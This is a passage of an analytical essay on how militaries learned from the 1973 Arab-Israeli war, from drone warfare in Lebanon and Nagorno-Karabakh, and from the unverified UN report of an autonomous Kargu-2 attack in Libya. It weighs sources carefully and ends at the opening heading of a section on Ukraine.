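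The evidence on the war's lethality is mixed. The two sides together lost more tanks and artillery than the US Army had in Europe, which would have alarmed anyone planning to fight there. But Israel lost aircraft at a lower rate than in 1967. By Owen's figures, it also lost fewer soldiers per day, 117 compared with 176 in 1967. About 40 per cent of Israel's losses came in the first four days, when surprise and bad tactics caused much of the damage.

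DePuy also drew lessons from the war selectively. Herbert traces DePuy's ideas about tanks, covering fire and small units to his service in Europe in the Second World War, and concludes that he saw "more continuity than change" in 1973. For example, the Israelis had found their old half-tracks too slow, but seemed satisfied with the American M113, a basic armoured carrier. DePuy still used the war to argue for a much more expensive infantry vehicle with an automatic cannon, which the Army was already trying to buy.

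### The Active Defense

The result was the 1976 edition of FM 100-5, *Operations*, which guided the Army's other manuals. DePuy meant it to guide training and help the Army defend its weapons budget. Its most disputed chapter described the Active Defense, a plan for holding West Germany against a larger Soviet-led army.

A covering force near the border would fight first, slowing the attackers and revealing where their main effort lay. The American commander would then move battalions sideways from quieter sectors to meet it. They would fire from prepared positions, falling back from one to the next and inflicting heavy losses at each. DePuy was wary of counterattacks because troops who leave their positions give up the defender's advantages.

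In January 1974 Brigadier General Paul Gorman, DePuy's deputy for training, argued that Israel had beaten larger forces through better exchange ratios, the number of enemy tanks destroyed for each tank lost. He wrote that the ratio had reached 50 to one in some battles. An army outnumbered five to one in tanks needs a ratio above five to outlast its enemy.

Lieutenant Colonel David Tamminen of the Armor School tested the idea in a war game set near the German town of Hünfeld. In an article in late 1975 he reported that the American side had destroyed 297 combat vehicles and lost 83, a ratio of about 3.6 to one, and concluded that an outnumbered covering force could win. Yet he warned in the same article that at odds of five to one, destroying three or four tanks for each one lost was not enough. The American side in his game may have faced better odds than that, but he assumed that the enemy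 would hardly get a chance to shoot back, and Herbert questions whether that was realistic.

Critics attacked the manual soon after it appeared. In September 1976 General Alexander Haig, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, wrote to DePuy that officers might turn advice meant for one theatre into fixed rules, and that a defender's ultimate purpose was to regain the initiative. Others said the manual reduced war to force ratios and neglected morale and will. Starry, who had helped shape the doctrine, took command of a corps in Germany that year and found no guidance in it on dealing with the Soviet forces arriving behind the first wave.

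Starry succeeded DePuy at TRADOC in 1977, and in 1982 the Army replaced the manual. Under the new doctrine, AirLand Battle, commanders were to seize the initiative and work with the air force to strike the enemy's following forces before they reached the front.

There is support for both manuals in the same war. Israeli gunnery on the Golan suggests that a smaller force can win by shooting better from good positions, while the canal crossing suggests that it has to attack. After crossing, Israeli ground troops destroyed missile sites, which allowed the air force to support them properly. This is good evidence for planning land and air battles together.

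Alessi-Friedlander (2016), in *Learning to Win when Fighting Outnumbered*, argues that Israel overcame the new weapons through bold manoeuvre and a willingness to take risks. On this account, the US Army had largely written that lesson into its doctrine by 1982 but never fully carried it into its fighting units, because the two armies' cultures and institutions differed too much. How boldly the Israelis manoeuvred is open to dispute. The CIA described the crossing as a bold stroke that they then exploited carefully, moving about 13 kilometres a day. In 1967 they had covered at least 160 kilometres in under five days.

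### Why the Army did not overlook this war

Egypt and Syria fought with Soviet weapons, so the war looked like a preview of one in Germany. There was therefore more reason to expect its lessons to apply there than those of most small wars, and DePuy clearly relied on that similarity. But similar equipment had not been enough to make the RAF accept all the lessons of the Spanish Civil War. The RAF could study German aircraft that it would later fight, but it still disregarded any evidence that threatened its plans for bombing.

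The US Navy also had reason to study the war, because the Arab fleets had Soviet-built missile boats and the CIA rated the Israeli navy's performance as excellent. Tomlinson compared the American services by asking whether each had the habits of an organisation that learns, such as questioning its own assumptions and sharing lessons widely. The Army gained most. The Marine Corps concluded that landings on a defended shore would be too costly against guided missiles, and the Air Force took lessons about control of the air, training and supply. According to the Air University Press review, the Navy mostly learned tactical points about the A-4 Skyhawk, which both it and Israel flew. The Navy had stayed focused on the Soviet fleet throughout Vietnam and saw less need to change.

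Israel's willingness to share information clearly helped, but it did not determine what the Army learned. Yang records that Army observers came back with opposite advice, some wanting more fighting troops in armoured units and others more supply and support. A friendly source also tends to give one side's view, and the CIA warned that its own information was flawed and incomplete.

NATO did not apply some of the other lessons from Israel. On the Golan Heights, Israel had dug a long anti-tank ditch and laid minefields on both sides of it. The Syrians planned about 30 crossings in their opening assault and made about 11. NATO, as Owen points out, built nothing similar along the border between the two Germanys, presumably in part because West Germany did not want to fortify a line it hoped would disappear.

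The Army's own needs explain more of why it studied the war so closely. In 1973 it was leaving Vietnam with its reputation damaged, conscription was ending, and two of its main weapons programmes, the Cheyenne attack helicopter and the MBT-70 tank, had recently been cancelled. A dangerous tank war gave the Army a clear purpose and a case for new equipment.

Accounts differ on how much the war itself changed the US Army. Sterling gives it the most credit. In Yang's summary, Starry's findings guided AirLand Battle over the following decade, making 1973 an exception among the foreign wars Sterling studied. Tomlinson also credits the war with changes in doctrine and equipment, but says several reforms, including TRADOC itself, grew out of Vietnam and the war only strengthened them. Herbert calls the war a catalyst and thinks DePuy's work on training and weapons would have led to new doctrine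 anyway.

Herbert is the most persuasive about the content of the lessons, because he shows that DePuy held most of his views long before 1973. Starry, too, said much later that commanding a corps in Germany settled his thinking about the deeper battle. But the war affected the timing. DePuy left doctrine out of his list of concerns in the autumn of 1973, and a year later he ordered the rewriting of all the Army's important field manuals.

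If the US Army studied the 1973 war closely because it supported changes that Army leaders wanted, that study is only weak evidence that the Army was good at reading foreign wars. Its leaders gave much less attention to experience that did not support those changes. Herbert remarks that the Korean War, which the Army had fought itself, had so little influence on the 1976 manual that it might as well not have happened.

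### The drones

Israel's use of drones attracted much less interest. Israel sent small unmanned aircraft over the Golan as decoys, so that Syrian crews would waste missiles on them. It still lost 51 aircraft on that front, so observers had some reason to see the decoys as a minor trick.

In June 1982, during its invasion of Lebanon, Israel attacked Syrian missile batteries that drones had helped to find in the Bekaa Valley. The drones could stay up for more than seven hours at 15,000 feet while sending back live pictures, Owen writes, and they also collected electronic intelligence. Decoys again tempted the Syrian crews to switch on their radars, which gave away their positions. Henkin reports that Israel destroyed 19 batteries without any casualties.

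The battle showed that Weizman had dismissed aircraft too soon. Israel used drones alongside jamming, specialised weapons and crewed aircraft, and their effects are hard to separate, so the battle did not show that drones alone had defeated the missiles. It also did not permanently settle the contest between missiles and aircraft. Henkin notes that in Ukraine neither side had won control of the air after 200 days of fighting.

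American forces were slow to follow Israel's example, although they had flown many drones over Vietnam. The Army began work on a small battlefield drone, the Aquila, in the 1970s but gave it up in the late 1980s after cost and technical problems. The Navy, which had learned least from 1973, moved faster. After Syrian air defences shot down two Navy aircraft over Lebanon in December 1983, it bought the Pioneer, a drone based on Israeli designs, in the mid-1980s.

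## Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020: armed drones in a 44-day war

In 2020 Azerbaijan won a war over Nagorno-Karabakh using drones largely in place of its small, weak air force, whereas Israel's drones in 1982 had helped one of the world's best air forces. Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region that other states recognise as part of Azerbaijan, but Armenian forces had controlled it since a war in the early 1990s. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September. Under a truce that Russia brokered on 10 November, Armenia gave up much of the territory and about 2,000 Russian peacekeepers moved in.

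In 2000, Azerbaijan and Armenia each spent about $150 million on defence. By 2020 Azerbaijan, with its income from oil and gas, was spending $2.2 billion and Armenia $638 million (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, *International Security*, 2022). Azerbaijan also had Turkey's help, and according to some accounts Turkish commanders oversaw the drone campaign.

Armenia had fair warning, because Azerbaijan had used Israeli loitering munitions against it since 2016. Armenia apparently shot some down in a short clash in July 2020, and an Armenian major-general boasted of destroying more than a dozen. *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Hecht, 2022) suggests that this success may have made the Armenians complacent. They had also spent scarce money on 35 second-hand Osa missile vehicles from Jordan, which dated from the 1980s and had never been upgraded.

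### Finding the air defences

Azerbaijan began by fitting old Antonov An-2 biplanes, a Soviet type often used for spraying crops, with remote controls and flying them at the front as decoys. When an Armenian air defense crew switched on its radar to track one, the signal revealed the crew's position, and Azerbaijan attacked with weapons that included loitering munitions. Israel had used decoys in much the same way against Syrian missile crews in 1982.

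Azerbaijan's other main weapon was the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish propeller-driven drone that watches the ground with a powerful camera and carries small laser-guided munitions. It could release the munitions from 8 to 10 kilometres away, beyond the reach of the short-range Osa and Strela-10 launchers that made up much of Armenia's air defence. The larger Kub, Krug and S-300 systems had enough range, but they were designed for bigger, faster aircraft, and Hecht thinks the drones were effectively invisible to them. The modern Tor could hit a TB2, but Armenia seems to have had only six Tors to cover a whole mountainous region.

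Calcara and colleagues also credit Turkish jamming equipment, which they say blinded radars that were still working. Rubin, who had run Israel's missile defence programme, thought jamming might have been the key to the whole victory, but wrote in *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War* (2020) that it was not yet clear how Azerbaijan had done it.

A former commander of the Armenian forces in the region said they lost half their anti-aircraft resources and 40 per cent of their artillery on the first morning, according to The National's *Azerbaijan fixes up captured Armenian tanks from Nagorno-Karabakh war*. He may have been exaggerating, but the effect on the rest of the campaign is well documented. TB2s flew far behind the front, struck guns, trucks and reserves, and found targets for artillery and loitering munitions. RUSI's *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*,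 published during the war, noted that Azerbaijan's casualties were concentrated among its attacking troops, while Armenia's were spread throughout the depth of its position. CACI Analyst (2021) reported that by the third week, ammunition was running low at the Armenian front and reinforcements were failing to arrive.

### What the pictures counted

Oryx (2020), a website whose volunteers count military losses, lists only equipment that a photograph or video shows was destroyed, damaged, abandoned or captured. It also names the weapon responsible where it can.

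| Equipment | Armenia, all losses | Destroyed | Destroyed, TB2 credited | Captured | Azerbaijan, all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 255 | 146 | About 85 | 103 | 62 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 82 | 32 | 13 | 48 | 72 |
| Towed guns | 250 | 138 | About 130 | 102 | None listed |
| Rocket launchers | 84 | 75 | About 60 | 8 | 2 |
| Surface-to-air missile systems | 39 | 34 | 19 | 5 | 1 |

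(Oryx's totals differ from its individual entries by a few items, so the TB2 figures are approximate.)

The TB2 did the most damage behind the front. Oryx credits it with about nine in ten of the towed guns destroyed but only about six in ten of the tanks; the Israeli-made Spike anti-tank missile destroyed 23 tanks. All 19 air-defence launchers that the TB2 is confirmed to have destroyed were Osas or Strela-10s. Loitering munitions destroyed every Kub, S-300 and Tor launcher for which Oryx could identify the weapon, so the TB2, despite its fame, did not defeat the more capable missile systems by itself.

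The two sides' losses of infantry fighting vehicles, the armoured carriers that take soldiers into an attack, were almost equal. This fits Hecht's account of the ground war, in which Azerbaijan's first attacks repeatedly failed and the later ones brought heavy losses. Azerbaijan admitted at least 2,900 dead, while nearly 4,000 Armenians were dead or missing. Hecht counted 563 pieces of equipment that drones had certainly destroyed, or about 13 a day. Scaling that up to match the Azerbaijani president's claims gives about 22 a day. That is serious damage to a small army, but infantry still had to do a lot of fighting.

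Photographic counts leave out any loss that nobody filmed, so the real losses were higher. Oryx also excluded portable missiles and loitering munitions from its list. Calculating a success rate requires the number of attempts as well as hits, but nobody outside Azerbaijan knows how many munitions the country fired, and the released videos, as Hecht puts it, show "only the successes – never the misses".

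The videos also distort the comparison between weapons. A TB2 films its own strikes, whereas a howitzer crew rarely sees its target, let alone films it. Hecht adds that some TB2 footage shows loitering munitions hitting targets, with the TB2 perhaps only spotting for them. Azerbaijan published the clips online and showed them on digital billboards in its capital, Baku, according to *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In *Beware the Hype*, Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky (2021) call this practice "warstreaming" and argue that it made drones look more important than jamming and good communications, which are hard to film.

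Early counts were more lopsided than later ones. On 2 November, The Dupuy Institute's *Losses in latest Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (2020) repeated Oryx's count of 177 Armenian and 26 Azerbaijani tanks lost, warning readers to treat the figures with considerable caution. That ratio was almost seven to one, compared with about four to one in the later list. Hard fighting in the last week explains some of the change, but evidence of Azerbaijani losses probably also took longer to surface, since the winning side had no reason to publish it.

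Both governments' figures were less reliable than the volunteers'. Azerbaijan claimed to have destroyed 61 air-defence targets by 7 October, cut the total to 27 two days later and claimed 73 by the end of the war. Armenia claimed to have shot down 264 drones. Its prime minister said on 19 October that it had already shot down nearly a dozen TB2s, according to Armenpress' *Artsakh downs another Turkish Bayraktar TB2 UAV*. Oryx could confirm two TB2s shot down in the whole war.

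### How much of this was AI

Very little of the drone warfare involved AI. Pilots on the ground flew the TB2 by radio link, chose its targets and fired its weapons. The converted An-2s also flew by remote control. Borchert and colleagues found that people stayed in charge of every system used in the wars in Syria, Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine before 2022. They speculated that some groups of drones might have electronically followed a piloted leader, but Hecht found no drone swarms in Nagorno-Karabakh.

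The loitering munitions are a more interesting case. RUSI reported that the Israeli Harpy and Harop can home on radar signals or use cameras and heat sensors, and can stay over the battlefield to pick out targets. In the radar-homing mode, a munition waits until a radar switches on, measures the direction the signal comes from, steers towards it and dives. It selects and attacks the target without further human action, so it comes close to being a fully autonomous weapon. Yet the task needs little or no machine learning, because an operating radar broadcasts its own position. Picking out a silent, camouflaged truck is a much harder problem. (The footage doesn't settle which mode Azerbaijan used in each strike, or how closely its operators supervised.)

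The war's signal was the combination of cheap, persistent observation with precise strikes. A crew that can watch a road for hours will eventually see the trucks that have to use it. Azerbaijan's president said several TB2s were constantly in the air, according to Yeni Şafak's *Azerbaijan’s Aliyev reveals secrets of role played by Turkey’s Bayraktar drones*.

The battle for the town of Shusha was a rough test of this, because fog kept Azerbaijan's drones from striking Armenian armour. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forest and over cliffs to reach the town, which some 2,000 Armenian troops were defending. The Armenians could use their tanks, but the attackers took the town in close street fighting with grenade launchers, portable missiles and artillery. Armenia accepted terms soon afterwards. Azerbaijan therefore won the most important battle of the war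 without its drones, although weeks of drone strikes on guns and supplies had already weakened the defence.

Apart from the jamming, this evidence should have changed AI forecasts very little. A Russian system called Polye-21 disrupted Azerbaijani drones for four days, which showed how much armies would gain from drones that didn't need a radio link. Onboard guidance later made this possible in Ukraine.

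### Precision strike for ordinary states

RUSI thought Azerbaijan's campaign resembled AirLand Battle, the American doctrine of 1982, and its analysts were impressed by the low cost rather than any new method. A country with a defence budget of around $2 billion had hit targets throughout the enemy's rear, which analysts once thought only great powers could do. A Harpy cost about $70,000, while the missiles that rich countries fired at drones could cost over $1 million each. RUSI expected the weapons to spread and Western armies to face them even against weaker opponents. It also thought good short-range defences and jamming could stop them if the defences became much cheaper.

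Rubin called the war a milestone in military affairs and, in a passage Hecht quotes, described drones grinding Armenia's army down to "the point of impotence". That description is hard to reconcile with Azerbaijan's 2,900 dead. Oryx's *A Monument of Victory* (2021) rejected the idea that the TB2 had succeeded only because Armenia's equipment was poor, citing the drone's earlier record in Syria and Libya.

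Calcara and colleagues tested such claims against three wars. If large drones had revolutionised war, they should have got through air defences, helped the weaker side and made close combat unnecessary. None of the three wars fitted this pattern. In Nagorno-Karabakh, the drones got through because Armenia's air defences were old, poorly connected and run by badly trained crews, and the drones did worse once Armenia brought in better missiles and jammers. Azerbaijan, the richer side, had the drones, and infantry still fought in trenches and streets.

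Mountains reportedly hid low-flying aircraft from Armenian radars, although the terrain had seemed to favour Armenia at the start, since defenders usually gain from high ground. CSIS criticised both armies for leaving their forces in the open, badly camouflaged and packed together. Hecht thinks better discipline would not have saved the Armenians, because most of the ground offers no cover, the TB2's cameras found vehicles hidden in woods and under nets, and an army that stays hidden can't bring up reinforcements. Hecht is probably right about this war, though CSIS's point about camouflage and dispersal still makes sense where there are trees and buildings to hide in.

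Analysts disagree partly because they chose different comparisons. RUSI compared Azerbaijan with great powers and found that it had gained a capability they used to monopolise. Calcara and colleagues compared it with Armenia and found that drones had added to the advantage Azerbaijan already held. Both findings can be true, and Hecht accepts something like both, arguing that drones changed little for countries with advanced air forces but were a huge gain for countries without them.

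Analysts mainly disagree about whether the drones' success in Nagorno-Karabakh would carry over to other wars. Oryx's examples of Syria and Libya don't settle this, because defenders there did shoot the drones down. Calcara and colleagues report that Syrian forces using Russian short-range defences downed ten Turkish drones in a few days in March 2020, and Borchert and colleagues put Bayraktar losses in Libya in 2019 and 2020 at 17 or 18. But Turkey's allies in Libya still drove their opponents back from Tripoli. A cheap drone without a crew can be worth using even if the enemy destroys many of them, so counting wrecks can understate its effect, much as it did for missiles in 1973.

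Turkey's role in the war also weakens the idea that any ordinary state could do the same. Besides drones, it reportedly supplied jamming units, planning help and experienced operators. Borchert and colleagues call this arrangement "War as a Service", in which one government temporarily lends another a working military system. Azerbaijan could have bought the aircraft with its own budget, but it probably could not have become so skilled at using them within a few months.

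### Who paid attention

Outside analysts paid attention to this war. Within days of the truce, World Politics Review's *What the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict Revealed About Future Warfighting* described "intensive interest" and a debate over whether tanks had a future. In 2021 a German defence institute concluded that Germany's forces "would have hardly stood a chance" against an enemy with drones like those used in the war. Calcara and colleagues quote this conclusion as an example of exaggeration. RSIS's *Drone Attacks in Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict “A Warning for Chinese Military”* (2020) reports that an article from a supplier to China's army called the war a warning for China.

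Britain had begun to pay attention before the war. In July 2020, ten weeks before Azerbaijan attacked, Army Recognition reported a remark by the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, about Turkish drones in Syria and Libya: "Even if half the claims are true, the implications are game-changing." In December, in *Defence Secretary's speech on defence reform*, Wallace praised the TB2 again, saying that its low price let commanders accept some losses. He mentioned Syria, Libya "and elsewhere" but not Nagorno-Karabakh. He also announced a new office to challenge the ministry's assumptions through war games and outside analysis, and said that Britain would keep its armour. Later that month Daily Sabah (2020), a Turkish newspaper citing the *Guardian*, reported that Britain wanted a new armed drone programme after studying the war. The war seems mainly to have strengthened a view that Wallace already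 held.

In the United States, the analyst Michael Kofman thought the military was looking for another war like 1973 to guide its spending. Kofman (2020) called the drones "an evolution more so than a revolution" and said they had mostly confirmed what air power does to an army with poor air defences. CSIS also thought the lessons were not new, noting that the United States, China and Russia were already developing interceptors and jammers against drones but were struggling to make them cheap enough to protect troops at every level. So American analysts largely agreed on the problem, and the war gave the army another reason to pursue programmes it had already started.

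Russia had information about drone warfare and experience with it. Its base in Syria set up a separate command post to counter drones in late 2017, and Borchert and colleagues report that Russian experts wanted jamming to become the main defence. According to one account that Hecht cites, Russian jamming brought down nine Azerbaijani drones near a Russian base in Armenia. In 2021 a Moscow research centre published a book on the war, *Storm in the Caucasus*. Even so, a Russian column on the road could still lack working air defence.

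Ukraine began buying TB2 drones in 2019, so the 2020 war cannot have prompted its first order. It first used one in combat on 26 October 2021, to destroy a howitzer belonging to Russian-backed separatists in the Donbas. Ukraine's general staff then posted a video of the drone's control screen (Cranny-Evans and Bullock, 2021).

### The TB2 over Ukraine

Russia's invasion in February 2022 tested the TB2 against a much stronger opponent. In the first weeks, Ukrainian TB2s destroyed supply vehicles and missile launchers in Russian columns that had spread out along roads, often ahead of their air defences or with those defences switched off. Once Russia had organised its missiles and jammers behind a steadier front, the TB2 became too vulnerable for routine strikes there, and Ukraine used it more cautiously, largely for observation. It still had some use, and Oryx recorded numerous TB2 strikes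 on targets inside Russia's Kursk and Belgorod regions.

In July 2022, *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) could cite Ukraine to support its view that armed drones are vulnerable. Borchert and colleagues deserve more credit as forecasters because they had already doubted in 2021 that Azerbaijan's methods would work against stronger air defences.

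In September 2022 Azerbaijan attacked Armenia again. *War Once More* (Janovsky, Mitzer and colleagues, 2022) reported that Azerbaijan used TB2s extensively against Armenian positions and again destroyed many targets. By then, the same type of drone could no longer operate freely over the front in Ukraine. The contrast suggests that the defender's strength mattered more than the aircraft. It also suggests that Armenia had not repaired its air defences in the two years since it lost a war largely because of their weakness.

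RUSI's broader expectation held up better in Ukraine than the TB2 did. Constant observation from the air and cheap, precise strikes made movement near the front extremely dangerous for both armies, but much smaller drones did most of the observing and striking. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, the 2022 study by Calcara and colleagues, examined only drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, so its title should not have been read as a forecast about small ones. Hecht considered small drones and urged armies to buy defences against them, but expected engineers to solve the technical side of the problem "fairly easily", which neither Russia nor Ukraine has managed to do.

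## Libya, 2020–21: a UN report of an autonomous attack that could not be checked

Turkish drones helped decide a war in Libya a few months before they did the same in Nagorno-Karabakh. But Libya made headlines in 2021 for a possible attack by a much smaller aircraft, and nobody outside the forces involved has been able to confirm the attack.

In April 2019 forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord (GNA). By the end of the year the front had stalled. Haftar's aircraft dominated most of the country, and his Pantsir missile vehicles easily shot down the GNA's Bayraktar TB2 drones. In November 2019 Turkey signed a military agreement with the GNA, and it then sent warships, air defences, artillery and advisers. The GNA went on the offensive on 27 March 2020, retook the western coast in April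 and pushed Haftar's forces away from Tripoli by early June.

This account comes from the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), written by six specialists who monitored the UN's arms embargo and other sanctions for the Security Council.

### What the Panel wrote

The controversy rests mainly on two sentences in the Panel's 548-page report. The Panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", for example the Kargu-2, had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops, as had other loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

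The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition with four rotors. STM (2026), the Turkish state-owned company that makes the Kargu, says one soldier can carry it and that it has a range of 10 kilometres.

The Panel did not state that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in any particular attack. The word "or" allows for the possibility that TB2s with human pilots did all the hunting. The second sentence describes the weapons' programming, and a munition that doesn't need a radio link may still have one. Onboard guidance can also let a munition attack without a link after a person has picked the target. "Find" suggests a weapon that looks for its own target, so the Panel probably meant a fully autonomous weapon, but it gave no place, date or target for an attack of that kind.

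The Panel also did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Its next paragraph contains the phrase "significant casualties", which some readers applied to Haftar's soldiers, including James Vincent in an otherwise careful article for The Verge that Rešlová's teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints. The Panel used the phrase for the Pantsir missile systems, which suffered these losses even when their crews used cameras instead of radar to avoid jamming. People probably died in the Pantsirs, but the Panel credited a combination of drones and autonomous weapons with destroying the systems.

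The evidence behind the two sentences is thin compared with the rest of the Panel's work. For the *Bana*, a ship that carried Turkish howitzers to Tripoli, the Panel had tracking data, a fuel receipt, the crew's photographs and written testimony from three crew members. For the Kargu-2, it listed a transfer by Turkey that it had identified on 27 May 2020 and attached a one-page infographic. A footnote lists the sources for its whole account of the campaign: confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank papers, the Panel's own analysis and social media. The footnote doesn't show which of them, if any, described an autonomous attack.

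The Panel had little chance to check because the pandemic restricted its travel, it reached Libya only in late November 2020, and Turkey did not give detailed answers to its questions about arms supplies.

### How it became a first killing

The passage was public from March 2021, but hardly anyone noticed it until late May. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Zachary Kallenborn and David Hambling with reporting it first. Kallenborn, a drone specialist, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case of an AI-based weapon killing someone.

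Many news outlets kept that "if" in the article but weakened or dropped it in the headline. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died. Aviation Week wrote that a drone in fully autonomous mode "may have attacked", under the headline "UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode". Two American radio stations, Connecticut Public (2021) and WRVO (2021), published the same NPR story, but only Connecticut Public's headline mentioned a first battlefield killing. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) went further in its text, attributing to the UN a finding that the Kargu-2 had contributed to casualties.

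Smaller errors made the story seem better established than it was. Several outlets dated the attack to March 2020, but that is when the GNA's offensive began, and the pursuit of Haftar's troops came later. Aviation Week reported that the claim rested on a single confidential source, but the footnote citing that source belongs to the Panel's next sentence, about Turkish jamming.

### What Turkey answered

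STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the Kargu-2 attacked on its own and said an operator had to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence-industry agency, also rejected the claim, saying in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkish forces had clear rules about who gives the final order. Gürcan (2021) got a more detailed answer from anonymous Turkish military sources. They confirmed that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times, but said the drones had steered themselves only as far as the target area, where operators on the ground decided to strike.

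STM's earlier advertising weakens its denial. Bode and Watts (2023) pointed out on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog that the company had promoted the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes" and using deep learning, a form of machine learning. But companies also exaggerate. In a 2025 press release, STM called a new version of the Kargu "fully autonomous" and a few sentences later described it diving on a target "under operator control".

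Specialists disagreed about the passage. In Vincent's article, Kallenborn said the Panel "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2 had used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, replied that the drone could work that way but "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the fighting, which makes it hard to tell which weapon caused any given casualty. Theatrum Belli, a French military site, objected that the Panel had worked mostly at a distance and, without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, could hardly have known that they were flying autonomously. This seems right, unless one of the Panel's confidential sources had operated the weapons.

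### Evidence that could settle such a claim

An attaché in Spain could measure the armour on a wrecked tank, but a video of the strike can't show whether the Kargu-2 was piloted or autonomous. The difference lies in software and may be a single setting. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge.

Wreckage is good evidence of which weapon was used. After a drone strike killed cadets at Tripoli's military academy in January 2020, Libyan army engineers collected fragments and identified a Chinese laser-guided missile. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reported that remnants of a Kargu-2 had also been found in the country. This supports the Panel's account of the drone's delivery to Libya, but not its account of an autonomous attack.

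Some components would reveal more. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that a drone that could not receive commands almost certainly flew by itself, and that one without a specialised AI chip probably could not have picked targets. Finding the chip would prove much less, because it might only have guided the end of a dive at a target a person had chosen. The Kargu-2 has a manual mode, so finding its radio receiver would not show whether a person was controlling it during the attack.

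The drone's flight log could show whether the attack was autonomous, if it recorded which mode the crew had selected. But a loitering munition destroys itself when it works, and military software is often encrypted. Investigators have far more material in Ukraine, where both armies lose drones in huge numbers.

A GNA operator or Turkish adviser could explain which mode the crew used, what they had told the drone to look for and whether anyone could call it off. This would be the most direct evidence of what the crew intended. But operators may lie to protect themselves or their government, and Gürcan's sources spoke for the side under suspicion. The soldiers under attack could testify only that a drone had dived at them. Kallenborn suggests that intercepted orders or discussions might help, and these would probably be more reliable than interviews because the speakers did not expect outsiders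 to hear them.

A recording of the radio traffic showing that a drone lost contact and still hit a truck would rule out a pilot steering it to the end, but not a pilot who had marked the truck just before the link failed. The evidence for full autonomy would be much stronger if the drone had come across the truck only after losing contact. Showing that would require the times of both events.

Reactions too fast for a person, and swarms that would need an unrealistic number of operators, are further clues to autonomy, according to the physicist Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024). In May 2026 STM had one operator launch 20 Kargus with live warheads in a Turkish exercise, and described the result as the "fully autonomous destruction of targets". One person can't steer 20 drones at once, so software must have done most of the steering. But this was a rehearsed demonstration six years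 after the fighting in Libya, so it is weak evidence of what an early Kargu-2 could do.

STM, the weapon's maker, must know which software it delivered and when, and how well that software recognised people and vehicles in tests. Its records could disprove the claim of an autonomous attack if the version in Libya had no working autonomous mode. If that version had one, the records would not show whether a crew had switched it on.

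Altmann thinks armies should create the missing evidence themselves. Under a scheme he and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed in 2013, each control station would record what the operator saw and ordered. It would also compute a short code from the recording, which would no longer match if anyone altered the recording. Inspectors would collect the codes and could ask for the recordings months later. This would let an honest army prove that a person had ordered a strike. The scheme depends on governments agreeing to it, and Turkey would not even give the Panel detailed answers about its arms deliveries.

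### What a forecaster should have concluded in 2021

By mid-June 2021, a careful forecaster could be nearly certain that Kargu-2s had been in Libya, because the Panel's findings, the wreckage and Turkish military sources all supported this. The forecaster could also see that STM had advertised an autonomous mode, but it had done so before the Panel published anything.

The Panel's two sentences were much weaker evidence that a Kargu-2 had picked its own target in combat. The Panel might have written them because a well-placed source had described such an attack, or because it had seen wreckage and looked up the manufacturer's claims. The denials by Turkey and STM were almost no evidence either way, since both would probably have denied an autonomous attack whether or not it had happened.

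Suppose, for illustration, that before reading the passage a forecaster had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that such an attack had taken place in Libya. The passage should have raised that to about 18 per cent if the Panel was twice as likely to write it after a real attack as without one, and to about 36 per cent if it was five times as likely. A low starting figure was reasonable. In August 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross told a UN meeting that armies used autonomous weapons mostly against certain types of object, for short periods, in restricted areas and under close supervision.

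The report should hardly have changed the forecast of how well the weapon worked. The Panel called drones and autonomous weapons together "highly effective" against the Pantsirs, but did not say how many Kargu-2s were launched, how many targets they hit or how many mistakes they made. It could have written much the same two sentences about a drone that usually attacked the wrong thing.

Even a confirmed attack would have been a "first" only in a narrow sense. The Harpy, which finds and attacks radars by itself, dates from the 1980s, and the Panel listed one among the weapons that reached the GNA. Kallenborn replied that a child carries no powerful radar for a Harpy to detect, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. That difference matters, so the important question was whether the software had recognised people or vehicles by itself, and the Panel offered no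 evidence on this.

The headlines about a first killing by an autonomous weapon were a false alarm, even if a Kargu-2 did attack someone on its own, because they went well beyond what anyone knew. But the lack of proof did not show that such attacks were rare. If outsiders can hardly ever tell when a weapon is acting autonomously, they will confirm few cases even when armies use autonomy often. In 2024, Altmann could still write only that early autonomous weapons "may have been used" in Libya. Forecasters who wanted to know how fast these weapons were spreading needed evidence that outsiders could count, such as how many drones still reached their targets under heavy jamming.

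## Ukraine, 2022–26: measuring AI in a war that is still going on

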